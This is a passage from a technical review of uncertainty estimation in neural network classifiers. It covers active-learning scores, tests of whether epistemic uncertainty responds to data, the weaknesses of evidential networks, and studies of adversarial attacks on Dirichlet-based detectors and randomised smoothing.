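| Blurred image | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 |
| Disputed image | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.647 | 0.224 |

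Ranking by total uncertainty selects the blurred image, although its label can't show which group is right because both groups gave each possible label the same probability. By contrast, if the disputed image's label is class 1, Bayes' rule raises the weight of group A from 50% to 73%, and if it is class 2, the weight falls to 7%. On average, the entropy of the two groups' weights falls by 0.224, which equals the mutual information.

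Differential entropy lacks this protection against ambiguous examples. It gives (34, 34, 34), which already has 99 observations, higher priority for another label than (14, 1, 1), which has only 13. Mutual information reverses this order.

One objection to mutual information is that it counts information about all the parameters, including those that don't affect the predictions that matter. Suppose a classifier will diagnose skin conditions, but its pool of unlabelled images also contains cartoons. The ensemble's members may disagree more about the cartoons than about any photograph of skin. Choosing images to label by mutual information would then favour the cartoons, although their labels might not improve the classifier's diagnoses.

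A more targeted score is the mutual information between the candidate's label and the label of an input that the system will face in use. This is zero for a cartoon if the parameters that determine its label don't affect predictions for skin photographs. For the disputed image in the example, it is 0.078 if each of the two groups would make the same prediction for the target input as for the disputed image. The score requires a sample of realistic target inputs, which may not be available when labelling begins.

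Examples selected together can also provide overlapping information. Once the disputed image is labeled, the score of an identical copy falls from 0.224 to 0.147 on average. Taking the 100 highest-scoring examples doesn't account for this overlap, so much of the labeling budget may go to near-duplicates.

Simpler methods often work as well or better. The active-learning tests by Hofman and colleagues included margin sampling, which selects the inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over all rounds of labelling.

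| Data | Single network, random selection | Single network, margin | Ensemble, mutual information | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Dropout, mutual information | Dropout, total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 93.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Synthetic table | 87.5 | 89.0 | 78.3 | 85.7 | 65.5 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 81.7 |

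On the synthetic data, mutual information did much worse than random selection. The learner started with 100 labels and, in each round, added the 100 highest-scoring examples from a pool of about 800,000. The selected examples may have overlapped too much, and the disagreement between models with so little training may have been unreliable. Hofman and colleagues suggest that mutual information did poorly because it discounts the aleatoric uncertainty of examples near a decision boundary, which are useful to label.

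The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 is not good evidence for mutual information, because selecting examples by total uncertainty gave the same accuracy, and even with random selection the ensemble matched a single network that used margin sampling. On the two tabular datasets (letters described by numerical features, and synthetic data), margin sampling with a single network trained on slightly smoothed labels gave the best results, 97.1% and 89.3%.

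These results contrast with the 2024 comparison by Schweighofer and colleagues, which favoured scores close to mutual information for active learning. The newer benchmark did not vary the share of inherently ambiguous examples, and mutual information should help most when that share is high. Margin sampling is a sensible default for a clean pool, but it would select the blurred image in the example above.

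### Which score to try first

| Task | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors or abstaining | Top-class probability, compared with total uncertainty on validation data | It equals the chance of being right if the probabilities are accurate. Total uncertainty sometimes works better on ImageNet. |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a prior network trained to give them flat Dirichlets | Differential entropy | It is highest for the shape the network learned to produce, and it stays low for ambiguous familiar inputs. |
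| Detecting unfamiliar inputs with an ensemble | Mutual information, compared with total uncertainty and a credal score | Mutual information ignores ambiguity that all members agree on, but the other scores often do as well or better on clean images. |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs with one ordinary network | Entropy after temperature scaling, or feature density | Both are cheap. Feature density can work very well on small tasks but did poorly on unfamiliar objects similar to ImageNet classes. |
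| Choosing examples to label from a clean pool | Margin between the top two classes | It needs one network and beat random selection on all three datasets. |
| Choosing examples to label from a pool with many ambiguous inputs | Mutual information, with a check for near-duplicates | It is zero when all members agree that an input is ambiguous. |
| Choosing examples to label from a pool with many irrelevant inputs | Mutual information with the labels of realistic target inputs | It ignores knowledge that would not improve the predictions that matter. |

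## Testing whether an uncertainty estimate reflects knowledge

A high AUROC shows that a score separates two groups of inputs, but not that it measures epistemic uncertainty. A more direct test is to change what the model could have learned and check whether the estimate changes as it should. Four such tests are practical.

| Change | Expected result | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Train on growing shares of the data | Mutual information falls, roughly halving each time the data double | It stays level, or it is already low while accuracy is still poor |
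| Add label noise or blur | Average entropy takes most of the rise | Mutual information takes most of the rise |
| Present a class missing from the training data | Mutual information rises for the new class but not for ambiguous familiar inputs | It rises for both, or is high for everything |
| Change the size of the network or ensemble | Mutual information stays similar if accuracy does | It shrinks as the model grows |

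### More training data

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved how fast mutual information should fall. For a Bayesian model trained on n examples, its value at a given input is approximately

1/(2n) × Σ σ_c²/p_c,

where p_c is the true probability of class c and σ_c²/n is the variance of the model's estimate of it. This is the small-spread approximation, ½ Σ Var(μ_c)/m_c, with a variance that shrinks as 1/n.

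The 1/n decline requires that the model can represent the true probabilities exactly, that different parameters give different predictions, and that the prior does not rule out the truth. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two conditions are doubtful for neural networks.

A coin is the simplest example. If a learner starts from the flat Dirichlet and counts flips, the sum in the formula is 1, so mutual information is about 1/(2n) for any coin that can land on both sides. The table gives exact values for a fair coin that lands equally often on each side, and for a coin with two heads.

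| Flips | Fair coin, mutual information | Fair coin, average entropy | Two-headed coin, mutual information | Two-headed coin, average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.653 | 0.035 | 0.252 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.688 | 0.0041 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.693 | 0.00042 | 0.0075 |

Wimmer and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 1% to 100% of the training images. They compared two methods, ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations. Total uncertainty and mutual information generally fell with more data, as expected. They also expected the average entropy, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, to approach its true value from below, but in three of the four combinations of dataset and method it started high and fell. They concluded that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are unreliable when data are scarce.

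The two-headed coin example shows that average entropy also falls under exact Bayesian inference when the labels are unambiguous, as they are for most digits. The fall is therefore not a sign of a bad approximation, but it does confirm that average entropy includes some ignorance as well as ambiguity.

A more serious problem is that mutual information started low in every case except the Laplace approximation on MNIST. The ensemble's value, for example, was 0.017 at 1% of MNIST. An estimate can fall as data is added and still be far too small at the start.

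### How much of an ensemble's disagreement comes from the data

Members of a deep ensemble usually train on the same data, so their disagreement need not follow the 1/n rule. Jain and Bates split the total disagreement into a part from the data and a part from randomness in training. They randomly reweighted the training examples many times, which imitates drawing new training sets, and trained a whole ensemble from different random starts on each reweighted set.

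| Task | Training examples | Disagreement from the data, relative to that from training randomness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 |

An ordinary ensemble's mutual information had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with the part of the uncertainty that comes from training randomness. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

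Their theory supports this conclusion less than it seems to. They proved that reweighting the data and refitting the model reproduces the Bayesian mutual information, but the proof assumes that each reweighted dataset has a single best set of parameters and that training finds it. Under those conditions the random start would make no difference, so the part from training randomness would be zero. That part is the larger one in all four tasks, so the conditions evidently do not hold for these networks.

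In another experiment, Jain and Bates estimated how reweighting would shift the parameters of a single trained MNIST network, without retraining it. The resulting mutual information was about a tenth of the value from dropout. They suspect it was lower because the method misses the randomness in training.

When the first test is applied to an ensemble, each member should therefore have a different subset of the data as well as a different random start. Otherwise the test mostly measures how training randomness changes with the amount of data.

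### Why evidential networks can fail the first test

An evidential network learns from labels, which never reveal the true second-order distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examined the consequences in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. According to the summary in Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), they found that minimising a loss does not push a network to represent its second-order uncertainty faithfully.

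For a Dirichlet with mean m, the expected logarithmic loss on label y is the average of −ln μ_y over the distribution. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least −ln m_y, with equality only when all the probability is concentrated at m. For a given mean, a higher precision therefore lowers the loss, however few examples the network has seen.

Precision also has little effect on the loss. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between the evidential loss and an ordinary loss at the mean shrinks in inverse proportion to the precision. With three equally likely classes, raising the precision from 103 to 1,030 lowers the expected loss only from 1.108 to 1.100.

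A penalty on evidence stops the precision from growing without limit, but the strength of the penalty then determines the precision. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) analyses the logarithmic loss plus λ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet. For one labelled example, the output that minimises this loss is the flat Dirichlet with 1/λ units of evidence added to the labelled class. If similar inputs carry different labels, the network divides the same 1/λ units among the classes in proportion to their frequency.

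| Penalty weight λ | Total evidence | Clear input | Evenly ambiguous input | Mutual information, ambiguous input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 1) | (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (11, 1, 1) | (4.33, 4.33, 4.33) | 0.073 |
| 0.01 | 100 | (101, 1, 1) | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 0.0096 |

These outputs are the same for a thousand training examples and for a million. Vacuity is also constant, so the network fails the first test even if training works perfectly.

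The usual evidential loss differs slightly because it exempts the correct class from the penalty. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* that nothing then limits the evidence for that class. With the logarithmic loss, the loss on a clear example falls from 0.020 at (100, 1, 1) to 0.002 at (1000, 1, 1), so training can keep adding evidence as long as it runs. The precision then reflects how long training ran and how large the weights are.

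Other researchers reached similar conclusions in 2024. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues compared evidential networks with models refitted to resampled data. According to Hayta and colleagues, Jürgens's group found that evidential uncertainty depends heavily on the training settings and need not vanish with unlimited data. Shen and colleagues found that vacuity stays constant as the amount of data grows, but showed that evidential networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs well.

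Shen and colleagues' two findings are compatible. The loss determines the precision only on inputs like those in the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, the precision depends on how the network extrapolates, and it may well be lower there. A useful ranking of inputs by precision is therefore no evidence that the precision reflects the number of observations.

### Replies and repairs

Liu and colleagues answer the critics by reinterpreting evidential training. In their Bayesian account, the network approximates the posterior after a single observation, whose adjustable weight corresponds to 1/λ. They accept that the resulting uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data, and like Malinin and Gales, they call it distributional instead of epistemic. This clarifies what the score means, but the network still fails the first test.

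Tang and colleagues change the training to penalise the evidence for every class, including the correct one. They also cap the evidence by computing it from the angle between the input's features and a learned vector for each class. This keeps the evidence from growing without limit. But their loss still scores each example without accounting for how many similar examples exist, so the ideal precision does not grow with the amount of data.

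Carlotti and colleagues put the amount of data into the output directly. They train an ordinary classifier and a separate estimator of how densely the training inputs lie around x, and then set

α_c = 1 + n × density(x) × probability of class c.

For example, with 10,000 training examples, an input with a density of 0.01 gets 100 units of evidence. An input with a density of 0.00001 gets only 0.1, so its Dirichlet is nearly flat. Doubling the data doubles the evidence in both cases and roughly halves the mutual information at the first input.

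The formula guarantees that this method passes the first test, so a fall in its mutual information confirms little beyond the formula itself. Young criticises such built-in declines because they assume that more data of the same kind must reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is not always true. The absolute count also depends on the units of the features. For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues estimated density from 640 features, and doubling the scale of every feature would divide every density by 2^640.

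The method did well at detecting unfamiliar images. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential network | 75.4 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Posterior network | 81.7 | 76.9 | 77.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1 | 90.7 | 96.3 |
| Density-informed network | 95.0 | 90.0 | 96.6 |

Without the density estimate, both AUROCs fell to about 50%. Without the factor n, they did not change, but the predicted probabilities for familiar images became far too flat. Their Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, rose from 0.098 to 0.765. Detection benchmarks therefore cannot show whether the evidence grows correctly with the data.

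A separate fault can cause an evidential network to assign high vacuity to its own training examples. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) proves that if a network outputs zero evidence for every class on an example, the gradient of the loss on that example is also zero, so the network cannot learn from it. One standard design reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 points below an ordinary classifier. One can check for this fault by computing vacuity on the training set. If many training examples have almost no evidence, training has stalled, and high vacuity on other data may have the same cause.

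### Added noise

Random label noise is especially useful because the correct average entropy is known. Suppose a ten-class dataset contains only clear images, and we replace 20% of the training labels with labels drawn at random. The correct prediction for each image is now 0.82 for its original class and 0.02 for each of the others, which has an entropy of 0.87. The entropy would be 0.50 if we replaced 10% of the labels and 1.68 if we replaced 50%. If the network's average entropy on clear test images is far below the correct value, it has probably memorised some of the wrong labels.

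Mutual information should change much less. After 100 flips in the coin example, the fair coin's average entropy is 0.64 higher than the two-headed coin's, but its mutual information is only 0.0007 higher.

Wimmer and colleagues made classes more ambiguous by reducing image resolution to about 3 × 3 pixels (10% of the original) and below, and by moving the classes of a synthetic dataset closer together. Average entropy generally rose, while mutual information stayed nearly constant and very low, even when accuracy collapsed. They had expected mutual information to rise somewhat, because noisier data make the boundaries between classes harder to learn. The coin example suggests that mutual information can correctly stay nearly constant if the amount of data is the same, but a very low value is harder to justify for a model that has learned little.

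The Laplace approximation failed this test on MNIST. At the lowest resolutions, its mutual information rose, but its average entropy stayed small and fell as the resolution dropped from 10% to 5% of the original.

For this test, the training data must contain the same noise or blur as the test data. Blurring only the test images makes them unfamiliar, so mutual information should also rise.

### New classes

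A test with new classes should also include ambiguous examples of the old ones. Wimmer and colleagues trained models to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on near-squares, which are ambiguous, and irregular polygons, which are new. The ensemble's results for the near-squares were roughly as expected, but for the polygons both its average entropy and its mutual information rose. With the Laplace approximation, most of the added uncertainty was mutual information in both cases, so that measure alone could not distinguish an ambiguous rectangle from a new shape.

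High uncertainty on the new class is not enough if uncertainty is also high on familiar classes. In Carlotti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard evidential network's predictions for SVHN images were closer to uniform than those of any other method. Its AUROC was only 75.2%, because its predictions were also uncertain for many familiar images.

Their experiment on the spectra of astronomical objects shows why uncertainty results should be reported with accuracy. They trained networks to distinguish galaxies from quasars and used stars as the new class. The ensemble's AUROC was 74%, the density-informed network's 68% and the standard evidential network's 49%. But the evidential network classified only half of the galaxies and quasars correctly, with large differences between runs. Three of its variants had an accuracy of 77%, the same as the share of quasars in the training data,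 so they had apparently learned to predict "quasar" every time. When a network has not learned the task, its uncertainty estimates are weak evidence about the method.

Reporting only AUPR would have hidden the problem. AUPR was about 99% for every method, including the one whose AUROC was at chance, because nearly all of the test objects were stars.

### Larger networks and ensembles

Mutual information can shrink as a model grows, even if the model has learned nothing more about the input. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The effect is easiest to see in an ensemble where each member is itself the average of several networks.

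Suppose two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and two predict (0.1, 0.9). The mutual information of the four is 0.368. If we pair each network with one that disagrees with it and average their predictions, both pairs predict (0.5, 0.5), so the mutual information between the pairs is zero. In general, the mutual information of all the networks equals the mutual information between groups plus the average mutual information within groups. Averaging M independent networks in each group divides the variance of the group's prediction by M, so the mutual information between groups falls roughly as 1/M.

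Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve and averaged the predictions within each group. As the groups grew, mutual information on SVHN images collapsed and the AUROC for detecting them fell modestly. Part of the drop in mutual information came from having fewer groups, since their number fell from 24 to two. When the networks' predictions differ only slightly, the expected estimate falls by a factor of 23, which is the product of 12 from averaging and 1.9 from having fewer groups. But the collapse also appeared in a regression example where Kirsch kept ten groups and increased their size from one network to 64.

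Widening a network can have a similar effect. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST and increased their width by a factor of up to 64. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on familiar digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. The AUROC for detecting the clothing improved slightly, so in this case the collapse made the values smaller but left them useful for ranking. A threshold set on the narrow networks would flag too few inputs on the wide ones. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that detection became significantly worse on CIFAR-10.

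Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble does. To test this, Kirsch learned ten masks for one wide MNIST network, each keeping only some of its weights. The ten resulting sub-networks recovered most of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble. However, the training rewarded the masks for being different, so some of the disagreement may have come from that training rather than from the original network. Kirsch also says the result doesn't prove the hypothesis.

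Kirsch also argues that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, whatever their random start. This holds only if the function each network computes before training is negligible. Young analyses a linear model with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover and leaves them at their random starting values in all other directions. If the starting weights have standard deviation s, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new input is s² times the squared length of the part of the input outside the covered directions. Doubling s therefore quadruples this variance, even though the data are the same. The fourth test should vary the scale of the starting weights as well as the size of the model.

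### Errors that all members share

A model can pass all four tests and still be confidently wrong, because mutual information compares predictions only with one another. If all ten members of an ensemble predict (0.9, 0.1), mutual information is zero whatever the true probabilities are. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* adds a third term, grounding, to average entropy and disagreement. Grounding is the KL divergence of the average prediction m from the true probabilities p.

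| True probabilities | Average entropy | Mutual information | Grounding, KL(m ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 0 | 1.758 |

The predictions are identical in all three cases, so no calculation based on them alone can tell the cases apart. On familiar data, comparing the predictions with labels can reveal the error, because predictions made with 90% confidence will be right much less than 90% of the time. This check isn't possible for a new kind of input, which has no labels.

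More data may not help either. If every training photograph of a boat includes water, networks trained on different subsets can all learn to recognise water instead of boats, and they will then agree that an empty lake contains a boat. A model that cannot represent the true relationship between inputs and classes will also converge on a single answer as the data grow, so its mutual information falls towards zero while its error remains.

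### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

The first test assumes that more training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young shows that this can be false even for an ideal learner. For example, suppose coin A is fair, and coin B has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. All the training data are flips of A, but the learner must predict B.

The mutual information between B's type and its next result is ln 2, or 0.693, and no number of flips of A changes it. One flip of B would reduce it to zero. Mutual information is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, so by that measure all of this uncertainty is epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as what more training data would remove, and more flips of A would remove none of it. The measure and the definition therefore can't both be right. Young proposes separating the uncertainty that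 more data of the same kind would remove from the uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove.

If B instead favours one side with a probability of 0.9, the mutual information is 0.368. Ten flips of B reduce it to 0.006 or less on average. But if only one training example in 10,000 is a flip of B, the mutual information is still at least 0.092 after 7,800 examples, so a dataset that includes a few relevant cases can behave almost as if it had none.

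Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of this problem. Their estimated mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Every network learned to predict (0.5, 0.5) for B, which minimizes expected loss when B's preference is unknown. This result applies to networks trained across many simulated versions of a problem, with B's preference redrawn each time. In an ordinary ensemble trained on one fixed dataset, disagreement about B could instead reflect the random starting weights.

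More data can raise mutual information. Suppose J and Y are independent fair bits, so their mutual information is zero. If a sensor then reports whether they are equal, J determines Y, and their mutual information rises to 0.693 nats. In a regression problem where the training data could not identify the relevant unknown, Young found a small but consistent rise, from 0.0115 with two examples to 0.0145 with 32. A rise in the first test therefore does not always mean that the estimate is faulty.

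Young turns this into a statistical test. If the training data cannot identify the unknown, mutual information should never fall as more data are added, so a significant fall rules this out. The test gave the right answer in all 20 trials, but it requires the exact mutual information, which is available only when the researcher has specified the possible models in advance. A result showing no change is also inconclusive, because mutual information may be falling too slowly to detect.

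For an ordinary classifier, a practical alternative is to label a few inputs from the region of interest, retrain with them, and measure mutual information on other inputs from that region. If mutual information drops sharply, but adding more of the usual data had left it unchanged, the model needed data from a different source. This comparison is only as reliable as the estimate of mutual information, so it should be checked by confirming that accuracy on those other inputs also improves.

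## What happens under deliberate attack

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. If the input is a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. If the classifier became uncertain about such inputs, it could reject them or pass them to a human.

Researchers hoped that uncertainty measures would detect adversarial inputs because natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise. A small artificial change will probably push an image off this surface, which would make an adversarial input a kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A measure that detects unfamiliar inputs should then detect it too. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) attributes this idea to Smith and Gal (2018), who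 studied detection using uncertainty measures from Monte Carlo dropout, including mutual information. Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already shown that attackers could evade many detection methods, but found dropout uncertainty harder to evade than the others.

The argument doesn't cover every attack. Some natural images lie close to a decision boundary, and a small change can move them across it while keeping them on the surface. The result is an ordinary hard image, which the classifier may get wrong as it might any other.

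### Early results with prior networks

Malinin and Gales tested the idea on CIFAR-10, assuming the attacker knew all the network's parameters. They scored a standard network by total uncertainty, and dropout and prior networks by mutual information. They trained one prior network to give uncertain predictions on CIFAR-100 images, and another to also do so on images altered by a simple one-step attack.

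Malinin and Gales define the joint success rate as the share of attacks that change the prediction and escape detection. They measure it at the threshold where it equals the share of natural images that the detector wrongly flags. With a ten-step attack that ignored the detector, the joint success rate exceeded 90% for the standard network and dropout. It peaked at 80% for the first prior network and 15% for the second. A rate above 50% means the altered images tended to look more certain than natural ones.

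In a more demanding attack, the attacker tries to swap the top two classes without changing the uncertainty. A perfect swap is undetectable from the output alone, because none of the measures depends on the order of the classes. For example, (100, 1, 1) and (1, 100, 1) have the same differential entropy, mutual information, total uncertainty and precision. Detection therefore depends on whether a small change to the image can produce such a swap.

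This attack produced the intended class almost every time against the standard network, but in 45% and 40% of cases against the two prior networks after up to 100 steps. The prior networks' AUROC for detection fell by only about 10 points. Malinin and Gales concluded that with appropriate measures of uncertainty, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern", though they called for stronger tests.

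Malinin and Gales ran a stronger test in 2019, after switching to reverse KL training. This time they trained the network to give altered images the correct class, but with a much wider Dirichlet distribution. In their example settings, the correct class has a target parameter of 101 for a natural image and 2 for an altered one, while every other class has 1. With ten classes, the mutual information of these targets is 0.035 for the natural image and 0.343 for the altered one.

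The attack could change each colour value by up to 30 levels and ran for up to 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, it reached a joint success rate of 25% against the prior network and 50% against the other models, including a network with standard adversarial training. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks computed on one prior network failed against another trained from a different random start.

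In these results, attacks took more effort but were still possible. At the threshold that lets through 25% of attacks, the detector also flags 25% of natural images, which few systems could tolerate. The 2019 paper also found that matching the whole Dirichlet, as the 2018 attack on prior networks had done, was harder to optimise and gave weaker attacks than matching only the class probabilities. The 2018 success rates of 45% and 40% may therefore have made the networks look safer than they were.

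### Four Dirichlet models under attack

Kopetzki and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. In the first version of their study (2020), they tested a posterior network, a prior network, a distilled ensemble and an evidential network. The attack changed the input in many small steps, and its radius limited the total size of the change.

The radii appear to be Euclidean lengths, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, a change of radius 1.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 5 of 255 levels. Malinin and Gales's 2019 test allowed radii up to 6.5.

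The first test measured whether certainty still separated correct predictions from wrong ones. The table gives AUPRs for CIFAR-10 as percentages. Judging by the values, correct predictions are the positive class, so the chance level equals the model's accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Precision, no attack | Mutual information, no attack | Accuracy, radius 1.0 | Precision, radius 1.0 | Mutual information, radius 1.0 |
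|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 89.5 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Prior | 88.2 | 92.9 | 82.7 | 37.9 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Distilled ensemble | 86.1 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Evidential | 89.8 | 97.9 | 91.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Much of the fall in AUPR reflects the fall in accuracy. But under attack, both scores did worse than chance for the prior network and the distilled ensemble, and neither was much use for the other two models.

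The paper reports the same figures for differential entropy as for precision, 92.9–98.7% without an attack and at most 24.9% at radius 1.0. This is probably a copying error. In a related test of detecting attacks, all 24 CIFAR-10 values are identical for the two scores, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Elsewhere, the paper gives a different range for differential entropy on the same unaltered images, 90.1–98.5%.

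The conclusion probably still holds for differential entropy. Under a weaker, one-step attack of radius 1.0, its AUPR fell to between 13.7% and 38.5%, and it did worse than chance for three of the four networks.

The second test was whether uncertainty could reveal the altered images. With equal numbers of altered and original images, a random ranking gives an AUPR of 50%, and a completely reversed ranking gives about 31%. At radius 4.0 on CIFAR-10, using precision as the uncertainty measure, the AUPR was between 31% and 43% for all four networks. The attack had therefore made most of the altered images look more certain than the originals.

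Mutual information gave nearly the same results as precision for three of the networks, but for the posterior network it gave 80.7%, compared with 31.2% for precision. This difference is more likely a numerical fault than a successful defence. Posterior networks have parameters of at least 1. With ten classes, mutual information times precision must then lie between about 3.7 and 4.5, so an input with at least 21% more precision than another always has lower mutual information. The two scores should therefore almost never rank two inputs in opposite orders. The rounding errors that affect mutual information at very high precision could explain the difference.

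### Why the score is itself a target

An attacker can also leave the predicted class alone and change the uncertainty. A Dirichlet network is a chain of smooth calculations from the pixels to the parameters, and the exact formulas extend the chain to the score. For differential entropy, the slope with respect to one parameter is

∂h/∂α_c = (α0 − K) ψ′(α0) − (α_c − 1) ψ′(α_c).

Anyone with access to the network can therefore calculate how each pixel affects the score, with the same tools used to train it. The exact formula also removes the sampling noise that made dropout slightly harder to attack in Malinin and Gales's tests.

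Good detection on natural inputs gives little protection against an attacker, because an AUROC averages over inputs that nobody designed to fool the detector. If only one in a million small changes to an image gives a misleading score, random noise will almost never produce such a change, but an attacker can search for one.

Kopetzki and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data. They attacked the scores by making familiar images look unfamiliar or unfamiliar images look familiar. The table gives AUROCs in percent at radius 1.0, with each attack aimed at the measure used for detection.

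| Network | Differential entropy, no attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Mutual information, no attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 87.0 | 20.2 | 30.3 | 82.9 | 47.7 | 9.5 |
| Prior | 62.4 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 48.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Distilled ensemble | 87.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 85.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Evidential | 88.0 | 15.5 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 32.1 | 15.0 |

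Every AUROC under attack is below 50%, so unfamiliar images usually received lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones. Neither measure is consistently more robust. For the posterior and evidential networks, mutual information was more robust when the attacker altered familiar images, and differential entropy when the attacker altered unfamiliar ones.

The posterior network's AUPR with differential entropy fell from 81.8% to 17.6% or 21.8%, depending on which images the attacker altered. Chance is about 28%, judging by the lowest values in the results.

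Even an attack with a radius of 0.1 reduced the posterior network's AUROC with differential entropy from 87.0% to about 71%. If spread evenly, a perturbation of this size changes each value by less than half a colour level, so rounding to a normal image file would erase it. An attacker who can send numbers directly to the network avoids this rounding.

The prior network in this study had an AUROC of 62.4% before any attack, compared with 98.5% for Malinin and Gales's prior network on the same pair of datasets. The results for the study's network therefore don't show how a well-trained prior network would perform.

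Vulnerability also depended on the data. On MNIST digits, with Japanese characters as the unfamiliar data, the prior network's AUROC with differential entropy was still at least 97% at radius 1.0. But on measurements of electric motors, a label attack of radius 0.1 cut the accuracy of all four networks from at least 98% to between 12% and 35%.

### Certification by randomised smoothing

A failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that small enough changes to an input won't alter the predicted class. It makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's decisions. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

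Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies receive the same one of two possible answers. The vote then cannot change within a radius of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.23. In practice, p is an estimate from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

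Kopetzki and colleagues applied this to the decision between "familiar" and "unfamiliar", using a threshold for differential entropy chosen on validation data. They then measured how often the smoothed decision was both correct and certified. These are the results for σ = 0.1, in percent, with ordinary training and with noisy images added to the training data.

| Network | Familiar, ordinary training | Unfamiliar, ordinary training | Familiar, noise training | Unfamiliar, noise training |
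|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 23.6 | 99.3 | 63.3 | 93.4 |
| Prior | 83.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 97.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 63.7 | 27.9 | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| Evidential | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 92.9 |

A detector that labeled every input familiar would score 100% on familiar images and 0% on unfamiliar ones, so a high value in one column means little by itself. With ordinary training, the two values add up to between 87 and 123, fairly close to the 100 that a constant answer would give. Noise training raised the sum above 150 for every network except the prior network, which only became more robust on unfamiliar images and less robust on familiar ones.

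More noise made the trade-off more extreme. With ordinary training and σ = 0.5, the posterior network's decisions were correct and certified for all the unfamiliar images and none of the familiar ones, while the reverse was true of the prior network. This is probably because heavy noise makes every image unlike the training data, so the scores of the noisy copies may all fall on the same side of a threshold chosen on clean images.

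A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can have one too. At σ = 0.1, the posterior network with ordinary training wrongly labelled 74.9% of familiar images "unfamiliar", with a certificate for each. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such cases worse than adversarial examples.

Certification also removes the main practical advantage of a Dirichlet network, its single pass, because it requires running the network on many noisy copies of each image. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, sampling error limits the radius to about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. The largest radii in the study are close to this limit, which suggests that it used roughly that many copies per image.

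### Robust training and later defences

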